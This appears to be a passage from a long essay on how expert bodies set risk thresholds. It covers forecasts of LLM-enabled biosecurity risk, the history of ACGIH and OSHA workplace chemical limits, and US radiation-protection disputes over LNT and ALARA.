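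Surveys in two other countries found similar patterns. In Canada, *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) linked toxicologists' technical judgements to their employer, gender and general view of the world. In Britain, *Evaluating Chemical Risks* reports that toxicologists in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than those in universities. When the British researchers gave toxicologists the same technical summaries of animal studies and asked how toxic the chemicals were, the toxicologists disagreed considerably.

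These findings don't prove that employers bias their scientists' judgement. People who are comfortable with chemicals may be more likely to take jobs in the chemical industry, and those who work there may see more products that turn out to be harmless. Whatever the cause, a committee of industry toxicologists would probably start with a more favourable view of a chemical than a committee of academics, even if every member were honest. The surveys covered attitudes and judgements, but nobody had to set a limit, so we don't know how far this difference would move one.

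The British toxicologists also doubted that animal studies reliably predict effects in people, especially cancer, yet were fairly confident that experts could assess human risks accurately. Those views are hard to reconcile for a new chemical, for which animal studies may be the main evidence. Some respondents may have been thinking of older chemicals with good human data. If they weren't, their answers look overconfident, and overconfidence makes it risky to let experts decide.

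A radiation scientist may also believe that very low doses are harmless and still want regulators to assume otherwise, in case that belief is wrong. Silva, Jenkins-Smith and Barke (2007), in *Reconciling Scientists' Beliefs about Radiation Risks and Social Norms*, examined how scientists move from their own beliefs about risk to the assumptions they think a standard should use. They reasoned that in a polarised scientific community, the opposing camps would differ systematically in the assumptions they consider appropriate, and that the use of precaution would vary too. Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2007), in *The Precautionary Principle in Context*, studied the same step by surveying American and European scientists about climate change as well as low-dose radiation.

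When a professional body recommends a single number, outsiders cannot tell how much of it comes from the experts' reading of the evidence and how much from their attitude to precaution. A regulator that wants to keep to the Red Book's division of labour could ask the experts to report the two separately, and to say how much they disagree about each.

### How well do experts predict what they cannot measure?

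An expert who recommends a limit for a poorly measured hazard may never find out whether it was right, unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained. The expert therefore has little opportunity to learn from mistakes, and others have little opportunity to check the expert's record. Researchers can partly solve this problem by asking experts to predict related events that will have a clear outcome.

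In 2025, researchers asked experts and forecasters to assess the danger that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind AI chatbots, might help someone start an epidemic. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, they questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, then revised that estimate for 13 scenarios in which LLMs had gained some new ability.

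The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do that until after 2030. But when the researchers ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025, at least five years earlier than most had forecast.

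A company or regulator that had relied on the experts' forecasts of the timing would have prepared its safeguards too late. Their advice on what to do may have been more useful. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Nobody has tested those estimates either, but companies and regulators can act on them without knowing when the danger will arrive.

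A later study found that experts had made the opposite mistake. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on tasks that model the steps for making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading LLMs. Five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 in the LLM group (5.2%).

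Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them:

| Median forecast of success | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew most about laboratory work made the worst predictions, perhaps because virologists have forgotten how hard their skills are to learn. The groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance, so Parry and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about which kind of expertise is better. In a larger comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts were about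 equally accurate on 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. This suggests that knowing a subject well gives people no special skill at predicting it. Specialists are still needed, because generalists learn much of what they know about a subject from specialists' published work.

Adding a margin in one direction would not correct the experts' forecasts, because they expected too little of AI on the virology test and too much of it in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other AI tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

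The laboratory trial was imprecise. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the results are compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The LLM group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks done at a computer from about 5% to over 17%. An evaluator could have found a large effect or almost none, depending on the test. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

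All these predictions could be checked against results, but the risk of an epidemic, which matters most for a threshold, cannot. By the rule of three, it would take about 1,000 years without such an epidemic to show, with 95% confidence, that the annual risk is below 0.3%. When Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to estimate that risk, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After the forecasters learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates moved much closer together, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This agreement is reassuring only if they changed their estimates because of the evidence rather than one another's forecasts.

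In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the uncertainty individual experts expressed about the future of AI and the disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the total variation. Disagreement on this scale makes the choice of experts important. A regulator who consulted a single expert would see only about half of the uncertainty, and a professional body that publishes one agreed figure can also hide the disagreement.

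### Who is entitled to choose?

In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues rejected the economic models' assumption that the public has a single best threshold and that the only problem is to find it. They argued that people choose between options that carry risks along with costs and benefits, rather than accepting risks in isolation. The same dose of radiation may be acceptable from a hospital scanner and unacceptable from a machine for fitting shoes, so physics alone cannot produce a limit that is right for both.

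Fischhoff and colleagues compared three ways of making such choices: professional judgement, formal analysis of costs and benefits, and "bootstrapping", which uses the risks people already live with as a guide to what they will accept. The American radiation limit for workers relies partly on bootstrapping, because it draws on a comparison with deaths in other industries. Professionals can handle details that no formula covers, such as how a particular valve ages in a particular plant, but outsiders find their judgement hard to inspect. Professionals also learn their judgement on familiar problems, so it is least reliable for new ones, and they may build in their own or their clients' values without noticing. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that none of the three methods is good enough to use alone.

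In *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz defined the limits of professional authority using two scales, one for uncertainty and one for what is at stake. When both are low, ordinary applied science is enough. When either is moderate but neither is high, society can rely on the skilled judgement of a professional, such as a surgeon or a senior engineer. When either is high, they argued, the experts' peers cannot check the quality of the work alone, and an "extended peer community" that includes the people who would live with the decision should join them.

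Local people often know things that experts miss, such as how workers really handle a chemical on a night shift, but they cannot supply a dose-response curve when no study is large enough to measure one. Someone also has to decide who belongs to the extended community, and companies with much at stake will want seats in it. Wider participation is therefore easier to justify for deciding how much risk to tolerate than for estimating how large the risk is.

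Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, wanted to move in the other direction. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he argued that public alarm, reactions in Congress and the technical uncertainties of regulation reinforce one another, so that the government spends huge sums on small risks and neglects larger ones. One of his examples was a waste site in New Hampshire, a swamp where no children played. It was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year, and the dispute was over spending a further $9.3 million to raise that to 245 days.

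Breyer proposed a small group of career civil servants with experience in several agencies, enough authority to set priorities across government, and protection from political pressure. The group would bring more knowledge into government without handing power to an outside profession. This would resemble delegating to an intermediary instead of directly to the expert, which Dessein found useful in some cases. But protecting the group from political pressure would also insulate it from the public. People may care whether they chose a risk, whether someone else profits from it and whether it could kill thousands at once, and an official who counts only expected deaths would treat those concerns as mistakes.

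Sheila Jasanoff doubted that anyone could separate the science from policy so neatly. For *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she studied the scientific committees that advise American regulators. Their members regularly made policy judgements while describing their work as science, but Jasanoff did not conclude that they should stop. She found that the committees worked best when scientists and officials negotiated where the science ended, and when the result was sound enough to act on without leaving people at risk for the sake of certainty. Her account favours advice over delegation, because negotiation requires an official with the power to disagree.

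That official also needs enough knowledge to take part. In *Key Analytical Capabilities of a Best-in-Class Regulator*, Paoli and Wiles (2015) note that the decision about how much risk counts as "safe" often goes unstated. They call the choice of acceptable ways to demonstrate safety a fundamental policy choice for the regulator, but warn that in practice a regulator often accepts whatever kind of proof its staff or the industry can produce. A regulator whose staff lack this knowledge may keep the legal power to decide but leave the actual choice to others.

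Majone wanted governments to rely less on limits written into law, which are slow to change, and more on non-statutory standards, which experts can revise as evidence improves. West Germany and France already regulated workplace chemicals this way. Experts there typically based the limits on health alone, and separate government commissions advised on how to apply them given cost and technology. But Majone also wanted much stricter procedures for whoever sets a standard, and he took his model from the American courts.

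Those courts had required the Environmental Protection Agency to hold a "paper hearing", in which it published its data and methods with each proposed rule, explained every step of its reasoning, and answered significant comments before making the rule final. A legislature could demand the same of a professional body. An open record would let outsiders look for the biases and hidden assumptions that the economic models treat as known. But the courts counted a comment as significant only if it was as detailed as the agency's own analysis, and a chemical company can meet that standard more easily than the people who work in its plant.

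## What happened when a professional body set workplace chemical limits?

American workplaces have had two lists of chemical limits for more than half a century. A professional body revises one every year. The other belongs to the federal regulator, which copied most of it from the professional body's list in 1971 and has struggled to change it since.

The professional body is the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). Industrial hygienists measure and control workplace dangers such as dust and fumes. Despite its name, ACGIH is a private organisation with no formal ties to the government. Its first members were federal, state and local officials; academics and industry consultants joined within a few years. Its committee on chemical limits has reported annually since 1946.

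The committee publishes Threshold Limit Values (TLVs), the concentrations in air to which it believes nearly all workers can be exposed over a working lifetime without harm. According to ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction*, anyone who uses a value must consult its "Documentation", which sets out the evidence behind it. The committee draws on studies of exposed workers, experiments on volunteers and animal tests, and prefers human evidence when it is available.

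Most limits on both lists are averages over an eight-hour shift. If the limit is 100 parts per million (ppm), a worker may breathe 150 ppm for two hours, 75 ppm for two hours and 50 ppm for four, because the average is 81.25 ppm. Some chemicals have a ceiling instead, which exposure must never exceed.

### How the 1968 list became law

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave the new regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), two years to adopt existing federal and consensus standards without a hearing or public comment. In 1971 OSHA used this power to issue about 425 chemical limits. Most came from rules for government contractors, whose limits were copied from ACGIH's 1968 list.

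OSHA had borrowed a fixed edition of ACGIH's limits, so ACGIH's later revisions had no legal force. To change a limit after the two years ended, OSHA had to publish a proposal, take comments, hold a hearing if anyone asked for one, and support the result with substantial evidence. By 1988 it had completed that process for only 24 substances.

### The benzene ruling

Litigation over benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many industrial chemicals, showed how much evidence the courts would want. In 1971 OSHA adopted a limit of 10 ppm from another standards body, the American National Standards Institute. Studies in the 1970s linked benzene to leukaemia, mostly in workers who had breathed far more than 10 ppm. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm.

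OSHA had no estimate of the leukaemia risk at 10 ppm. It relied on a general policy for cancer-causing chemicals, under which it presumed that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as industry could manage. OSHA estimated that the new rule would require about $266 million of investment and lower the exposure of 35,000 workers.

The Supreme Court rejected the rule by five votes to four. In the leading opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Stevens (1980) held that OSHA must first show that the current limit probably left a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. OSHA did not need scientific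 certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

An industry witness had testified that, even on the most cautious extrapolation, existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life that comes to 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000, which is half the risk that Stevens thought might justify action. OSHA could have argued that this risk was significant, but it rejected the estimate and insisted that nobody could quantify the benefit.

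The ruling moved the burden of proof from industry to the regulator. With a poorly measured hazard, that can decide the outcome, because neither side may be able to prove its case. OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit in 1987, after preparing the risk estimate it had lacked.

### An attempt to update 428 limits at once

OSHA calculated that at that pace it would need decades to review the chemicals already in use and would never catch up with new ones. In June 1988 it therefore proposed to update hundreds of limits in a single rule. It considered a substance only if ACGIH recommended a limit for it and OSHA had either no limit or a less strict one. This saved time, but it let ACGIH determine which dangers OSHA would review. OSHA left out 42 substances for which the government's own research institute had recommended limits, because ACGIH had not set a value for them.

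The final rule, issued in January 1989, covered 428 substances. It lowered 212 limits, created 164 new ones and left nearly all the rest unchanged. About 90% of the final limits matched ACGIH's values exactly. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year.

Industry groups sued because they thought OSHA had not justified the limits. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, sued because it thought many of them were too weak. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule. In *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*, Judge Fay (1992) accepted that OSHA could put many substances into one rule, but held that OSHA had to justify each limit with separate evidence.

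For most substances, OSHA had summarised some studies and then set a limit without estimating the risk or explaining how the studies led to that limit. Its limit for bismuth telluride seemed to rest on one study, in which animals showed almost no effects at several times that limit. For aluminium welding fumes, it cited no study at all. OSHA said it had added safety margins case by case, but did not explain how it chose them.

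The court also found limits that looked too lenient. OSHA estimated that its new limit for vinyl bromide would still allow 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers over a working lifetime, and its only explanation was that it lacked the time and staff for a closer analysis.

OSHA also had to show that each affected industry could afford to comply, but it had averaged the costs over broad groups. It compared the cost of controlling a dry-cleaning solvent with the income of all "personal services", a category that included funeral homes, barbers and photography studios. Dry cleaners said the burden on them was more than ten times OSHA's estimate.

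Fay accepted that OSHA could rely on ACGIH as it would on any expert consultant, without repeating its research. But ACGIH had written in the introduction to its list that some limits protected against illness and others against irritation or nuisance. The law required OSHA to determine whether there was a significant risk of material harm and whether industry could feasibly reduce it. A regulator that adopts a professional body's limit therefore still has to give its own reasons when the legal test differs from the one the experts used.

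The court accepted that OSHA might be right that this was the only practical way to update the limits, but said that in that case Congress would have to change the law. In 1993 OSHA went back to enforcing the 1971 limits. Its notice of the change, *Air Contaminants* (1993), stated that many of them were out of date and did not protect workers well enough. Some of the states that run their own safety programmes kept the 1989 limits, so workers doing the same job could have different legal protection in different states.

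### The gap since then

OSHA can still change limits one substance at a time, and it has done so for two of the three substances below. The figures are in micrograms per cubic metre of air, with the year each body adopted its limit.

| Substance | OSHA limit | ACGIH value |
|---|---|---|
| Crystalline silica (fine dust from cut stone and sand) | 50 (2016) | 25 (2006) |
| Beryllium (a light metal used in alloys) | 0.2 (2017) | 0.05 (2009) |
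| Manganese (a metal found in welding fumes) | 5,000, as a ceiling (1971) | 20, as an average for fine dust (2013) |

The manganese figures are not directly comparable, because OSHA's ceiling applies to all the manganese in the air at any moment, while ACGIH's figure is a shift average for particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. But the method of measurement explains little of a difference that large. OSHA's earlier beryllium limit of 2 micrograms stood for 46 years before the 2017 change made it ten times stricter.

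OSHA's most recent proposals on chemicals concern equipment more than exposure. Mondaq's *OSHA Announces Public Hearings This Summer For Over 20 Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that OSHA proposed in July 2025 to let employers use more types of respirator for 16 substances, including benzene and lead, and has scheduled public hearings starting in August 2026.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the separate regulator for mines, lowered its silica limit in 2024. Industry groups sued, and the court considering the case ordered the agency to suspend the rule's deadlines until it decides. Mines must meet the older standards in the meantime, according to Bradley (2026) in *Delay Of Silica Rule Amendments, Pending Judicial Review*. In November the agency proposed to keep the new limit but change the rule's requirements for medical checks and air monitoring, according to Occupational Health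 & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026).

Other countries' lists also fall out of date. ICMM's *The Setting and Use of Occupational Exposure Limits*, a report for the mining industry, notes that some national limits have gone decades without review. OHS Reps' *Exposure Standards for Chemicals*, a guide for workers' safety representatives, complained that the Australian system had broken down and left workers with outdated limits. But a government can replace a whole list if its law allows, as Australia later did on 1 December 2026, although the state of Victoria gave employers until late 2029 to adjust to the new limits for 15 substances. The American freeze therefore results more from the procedure that Congress and the courts imposed on OSHA than from anything common to all regulators.

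### Who supplied ACGIH's evidence?

ACGIH's freedom to revise its values is an advantage only if the values are sound. For *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988), two independent occupational health consultants read the 1986 Documentation for every chemical and judged whether unpublished information from companies had been important in setting its value.

Castleman and Ziem found 104 such substances out of fewer than 600. For 15 of these, the Documentation cited nothing else. They acknowledged that other experts would draw up a slightly different list, since deciding what counted as important took judgement. In 1985 the New Jersey Department of Health had asked ACGIH and the companies for unpublished material on 67 substances, for its chemical fact sheets. Castleman and Ziem reanalysed the results and searched government files, but found written copies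 of far less than half of the material they sought. The committee's former chairman, Herbert Stokinger, told them that some of it had arrived by telephone. The missing documents are a more serious problem than the exact count, because nobody outside the committee can check evidence that no longer exists.

Company scientists also helped write the values. Dow Chemical's V. K. Rowe became a liaison member of the committee in 1970, with his colleague Theodore Torkelson as alternate, and James Morgan of DuPont joined in 1972. Committee minutes from 1972 to 1976 show that it gave them the main responsibility for reviewing their own employers' products. Torkelson handled Dow's pesticide chlorpyrifos, for example, and Morgan handled DuPont's pesticide methomyl. The two men were also two of the four members of a subcommittee on substances that cause cancer.

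Hervey Elkins, a long-serving member, complained about this when he retired in 1975. He wrote that volunteers had found the committee's limit for ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of antifreeze, intolerable within minutes or even seconds. He believed that an industry representative had proposed it. He added that industry representatives often recommended limits well above the levels at which their own companies' plants took action.

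Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a 1966 DuPont memo that advised staff to report data ACGIH could use, particularly where DuPont thought a limit was too low.

The committee had reason to work with companies, which held most of the evidence. Before 1971 no federal agency regulated chemical hazards across general industry, state agencies had few staff and little equipment, and university researchers depended on companies for funds and access to workplaces. Stokinger had spent years asking companies for data, and in 1969 he called the chemical industry's contribution pathetic. In the earlier model's terms, company scientists brought the committee both more knowledge and more bias. Excluding them would have made the committee more independent but often less informed.

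### Did the values protect workers?

If ACGIH's values met their definition, few people exposed below them should have fallen ill. Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested this with the committee's own evidence. They tracked down most of the human studies cited in the 1976 Documentation and kept those that clearly reported both the exposure and the number of people affected. These studies covered 158 groups of people exposed to 70 substances. Half the groups had about ten members or fewer.

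Among people exposed at or below the limit, 17% had suffered the effect it was meant to prevent. That average would be 27% without one study of 1,182 workers exposed to the explosive tetryl, of whom only 4% were affected. For irritant chemicals, the figure was 53%. A similar analysis of the 1986 Documentation gave 14%.

Roach and Rappaport then looked for what the values did follow. If the committee had set them all at similar levels of safety, exposure measured as a multiple of the value should predict how many people were affected. It hardly did. But the values did track the exposures that the studies had reported, and typically fell within a factor of two of them. The table gives r², the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for:

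| Relationship | 1976 values | 1986 values |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure relative to the value, and share of people affected | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| The value, and the exposure reported in the studies | 0.26 | 0.61 |

They concluded that the values mostly reflected what the committee thought industry could already achieve.

The second row is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A very toxic chemical will get a low limit, and factories and experimenters will also keep exposure to it low, so limits and exposures would rise and fall together even if the committee had considered only health. Another weakness is that the percentages include people who would have had their symptoms anyway, and headaches and tiredness are common even without exposure to solvents.

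A direct comparison with the original studies is harder to dismiss. For 28 substances, Roach and Rappaport compared the committee's stated aim in setting the limit with what the cited studies had found at lower exposures. For 21 of them, the studies had reported harm or irritation at those lower exposures. The committee set a limit of 0.1 ppm for chlorine dioxide, a bleaching agent, to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, but a study it cited had found slight bronchitis in 7 of 12 workers exposed to less than that.

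A remark by Stokinger in 1968 also supports their conclusion. He argued that years of industrial experience could produce "realistic" values and avoid large safety factors that led to "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes". Weighing cost against health is reasonable, and the law tells OSHA to consider feasibility. But a value that already includes a judgement about cost misleads people if its definition mentions only health.

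ACGIH's leaders defended the values. Ernest Mastromatteo, who chaired the committee in 1988, described them as health-based recommendations drawn from published research, but accepted that they might not protect unusually sensitive workers. Stokinger wrote that in more than 40 years nobody had suffered serious harm while exposures stayed within the values. The committee's revisions make his claim hard to accept. Between 1945 and 1988, the recommended limit for benzene fell from 100 ppm to 10, and the limit for vinyl chloride, which causes a rare liver cancer, fell from 500 ppm to 5.

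ACGIH also published written rules for the committee in 1989, and it now requires members to disclose conflicts of interest. Anyone who submits an unpublished study must now allow ACGIH to release it on request. These rules address the problems of missing documents and company authors, but they do not correct the 1968 list, which is still the source of many of OSHA's limits.

Other governments didn't provide much of an independent check either. West Germany, Britain, Japan and Sweden all built their national lists on ACGIH's values, so agreement between countries often meant that they had copied the same committee. When German experts reviewed the evidence behind 150 of their own limits, they found that fewer than 10% had enough support from animal tests and field experience. A later review of 300 more gave a similar result.

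### Another profession, another idea of harm

Soviet toxicologists, who worked largely apart from ACGIH, often set much stricter limits because they counted any detectable change in the body as a threat. Majone explains that Western experts started with doses that clearly caused illness and moved down until they could no longer detect harm, while Soviet experts started at zero and moved up until a sensitive test, often of an animal's conditioned reflexes, showed the first significant change. The Soviet experts then set the limit below that dose.

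Toluene, a common paint solvent, shows how a limit depends on which effects count as harm. ACGIH chose 100 ppm in the 1970s because volunteers at 200 ppm had slower reactions and poorer coordination. In an older experiment, people exposed to 100 ppm for eight hours had felt tired and sleepy, and one of two people exposed to 50 ppm had become drowsy with a very mild headache. People who regard drowsiness as a passing discomfort can accept 100 ppm, but those who regard it as an early sign of damage to the nervous system need a limit below 50 ppm, such as the Soviet limit of about 13 ppm.

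Soviet experts also gave less weight to studies of sick workers, because they saw such studies as evidence that prevention had already failed. Western experts relied on them more and sometimes treated them as decisive. A government could not have settled this difference by asking which group knew more toxicology. The Netherlands later assigned the health assessment and the practical limit to different committees, which made the two kinds of judgement easier to tell apart.

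### What the freeze preserved

ACGIH usually lowered limits sooner than OSHA, but not always. The government's research institute, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, recommended a limit of 1 ppm for benzene in 1976, and OSHA made that the legal limit in 1987. ACGIH's limit was still 10 ppm in 1988. Roach and Rappaport thought the institute should take over advising OSHA, because its full-time staff were independent of industry and unions and sent their drafts to outside reviewers.

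OSHA also considered more than health in its decisions. Its 1978 benzene rule exempted petrol stations, where more than 795,000 people worked. The rule applied the same limit to every other industry, largely because that was easier to administer, although some unions argued that certain industries could meet a lower one.

The important difference between the two bodies was that ACGIH could correct its mistakes. Critics could influence its annual revisions, and most of the values it changed became stricter. OSHA copied the 1968 values, including any concessions to industry, and the procedures meant to hold OSHA accountable then made those concessions very hard to remove. Where a 1971 limit is still in force, American law may require only the level of protection that factories could manage in the 1960s.

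## What happens when radiation experts, regulators and politicians disagree?

Workplace chemicals had one main professional body and one main regulator, but American radiation protection has several of each, and they have disagreed about limits for decades. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the linear no-threshold (LNT) model and the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), two foundations of its rules. Thirteen months later the NRC proposed to keep the LNT model and drop ALARA. Health physicists are divided over whether this was the right choice.

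### Who recommends and who decides

The ICRP writes recommendations for the world and the NCRP writes them for the United States. The NCRP grew out of a 1929 committee on X-rays and radium, and Congress chartered it in 1964. Its president, Higley (2025), describes it in *NCRP Comments on Enhancing NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* as a council of 100 experts that works by consensus.

The Health Physics Society (HPS), founded in 1956, is the profession's membership body and publishes position statements on what radiation limits should be. In *Health Physics Society Presentation to US NRC*, its president, Lewandowski (2025), calls it independent of government and industry, though many of its members work for one or the other.

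Authority to decide is split among several federal agencies and the states. Alongside the NRC, most states license many users of radioactive materials, under agreements that require them to keep their rules compatible with the NRC's. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets standards for radiation in the wider environment and oversees the clean-up of the worst contaminated sites. The Energy Department makes its own rules for its laboratories, former weapons plants and contractors.

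The HPS has long complained that these agencies coordinate badly and confuse the public. It wants one independent federal agency to set every radiation standard, in line with the recommendations of the ICRP and the NCRP. Those recommendations sometimes differ, which complicates the proposal.

### Why American workers kept the older limit

The ICRP published its newer advice on public exposure in 1985, early enough for the NRC to include it in its 1991 rule. The ICRP's lower limit for workers, 2 rem a year, came at the end of the NRC's rulemaking, and the NRC rejected it. An American worker may therefore receive 25 rem over five years, while the ICRP would allow 10. On the linear model, a worker who received the American maximum every year would have two and a half times the added cancer risk of one who received the ICRP's maximum.

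According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), some of its staff recommended in 2008 that it move towards the ICRP's latest advice, and in 2012 they asked to develop the case for a lower worker limit. The commissioners, who run the agency, refused and allowed work only on newer methods of calculating dose. When the staff invited comments in 2014, they received 90 individual replies and about 3,000 form letters. Most comments opposed the revision, largely because the writers doubted that the safety benefits would justify the cost, and the NRC dropped the project in 2016.

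American experts did not all side with the ICRP either. In 2010 the HPS said the country's standards for workers had been adequate for 50 years. In 1993 the NCRP also kept 5 rem as its recommended annual limit for workers, but added a lifetime limit of 1 rem for each year of age. That would limit a 40-year-old to a total of 40 rem, whereas the NRC's rules, which have no lifetime limit, would allow 100 rem for a 40-year-old who started work at 20.

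The eye is a clearer case of the regulator declining expert advice. The NCRP recommends cutting the yearly limit for the lens from 15 rem to 5, because cataracts seem to begin at lower doses than experts once believed. The ICRP goes further and recommends an average of 2 rem a year over five years, with no single year above 5. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC calls the findings preliminary and keeps the limit at 15 rem, noting that this is less than half of the ICRP's new threshold for cataracts, about 50 rem. But the ICRP applies that threshold to dose accumulated over years as well as to a single exposure, and a worker who reached the NRC's limit every year would pass 50 rem in the fourth year.

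### Two regulators, two clean-up levels

Regulators have also disagreed with each other. In 1997 the NRC decided that a cleaned-up nuclear site could add at most 25 millirem a year (a millirem is a thousandth of a rem) to the dose of the people most exposed, and that operators should go lower where that was reasonable. The EPA considered 25 too high. It wanted a limit of 15, and it wanted groundwater at the site to meet drinking-water limits.

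The NRC started from its dose limit for the public, 100 millirem a year, and allowed any one site a quarter of it, since a person may live near several sources. The EPA started from lifetime cancer risk, which its clean-up programme tries to keep between one in a million and one in 10,000, and worked back to a dose. It estimated that even 15 millirem a year carried a risk of about 3 in 10,000, which it accepted as close enough to that range.

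The EPA and the NRC disagreed about how much risk should be allowed to remain at a former nuclear site. Both used the linear model, so a better dose-response curve would not have ended the argument. In 2002 they agreed that the NRC would consult the EPA about sites where contamination exceeded certain levels, but each kept its own limit. The HPS's position matches the NRC's, because it considers 25 millirem a year a suitable limit for each controllable source.

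### ALARA and the professional's judgement

The NRC's duty to go lower at a clean-up site is an example of ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable". In 1959 the ICRP asked for doses "as low as practicable". It later changed "practicable" to "reasonably achievable", and it now calls the principle "optimisation". If every dose carries some risk, doses below the legal limit still carry risk that could be avoided. But reducing a dose costs money, so at some point it is reasonable to stop.

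Suppose a plant operator values each rem spared a worker at $5,000. A $10,000 shield is worth building if it spares the crew a total of 4 rem, a benefit of $20,000, but not if it spares them only 1 rem. The point where further protection stops being worth the money differs from job to job, and someone who knows the plant has to find it.

ALARA therefore divides authority between the regulator and the profession. The regulator sets a maximum dose, and practitioners on site, usually health physicists, decide how far below it people's doses should stay. In effect, the profession sets the working threshold in each plant or hospital, subject to an inspector's view of what was reasonable.

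Critics object to that discretion. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Texas Public Radio that ALARA was a fair idea but in practice pushed companies into ever stricter measures, because people disagree about what is reasonable. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to posting a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and then telling drivers to go as slowly as they reasonably can. Most states do have a milder version of that rule, requiring drivers to go no faster than conditions allow.

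Three petitions in 2015 had already asked the NRC to remove ALARA and stop using LNT as the main basis for its standards. They also asked it to raise the worker limit to 10 rem, apply the same limit to the public, and end the stricter limits for pregnant women and children. A central argument was hormesis, the theory that small doses are beneficial. The NRC denied the petitions in 2021. It found no authoritative scientific body that supported hormesis as a basis for regulation. It also explained that ALARA requires operators to take reasonable measures, not to achieve the lowest possible dose.

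### From the executive order to the proposed rule

Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on 23 May 2025, reopened both questions. It aimed to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the order described LNT and ALARA as lacking a "sound scientific basis" and producing irrational results, such as protecting people from doses below natural background. The order directed the NRC to reconsider both, to consult the Energy Department, the EPA and the Defense Department, and to consider "determinate" limits. Exposure below a determinate limit counts as safe, and nobody has to reduce it further. The NRC already has such limits for injuries like skin burns, which occur only above an observable threshold dose.

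The profession responded quickly. On 9 and 10 June the HPS and the NCRP held two open forums, which drew nearly 800 and nearly 600 people, most of them HPS members. On 27 June Caffrey and two other academic health physicists, Amir Bahadori and Shaheen Dewji, published their own recommendations. The American Nuclear Society's *Health physicists respond to EO* (2025) describes the recommendations as an attempt to streamline policy while keeping protection strong.

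At an NRC public meeting held on 16 July to gather views, the two professional bodies gave different accounts of the science. Lewandowski presented the HPS positions that LNT oversimplifies the dose-response relation and cannot reliably predict cancers from low exposures. According to the HPS, any effects below about 10 rem are not statistically different from zero. Higley stood by the NCRP's 2018 review, which had reaffirmed LNT as practical and protective, with no better model available. She offered to revisit that conclusion if the NRC asked, and to re-examine the 1 millirem a year that the NCRP treats as a negligible dose.

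Neither the HPS nor the NCRP had called for abandoning ALARA. The HPS wanted to keep it for public exposure, taking economic and social factors into account, because studies could not rule out small risks. Higley described ALARA as a balance that the NCRP could adjust if the NRC thought some factors were undervalued.

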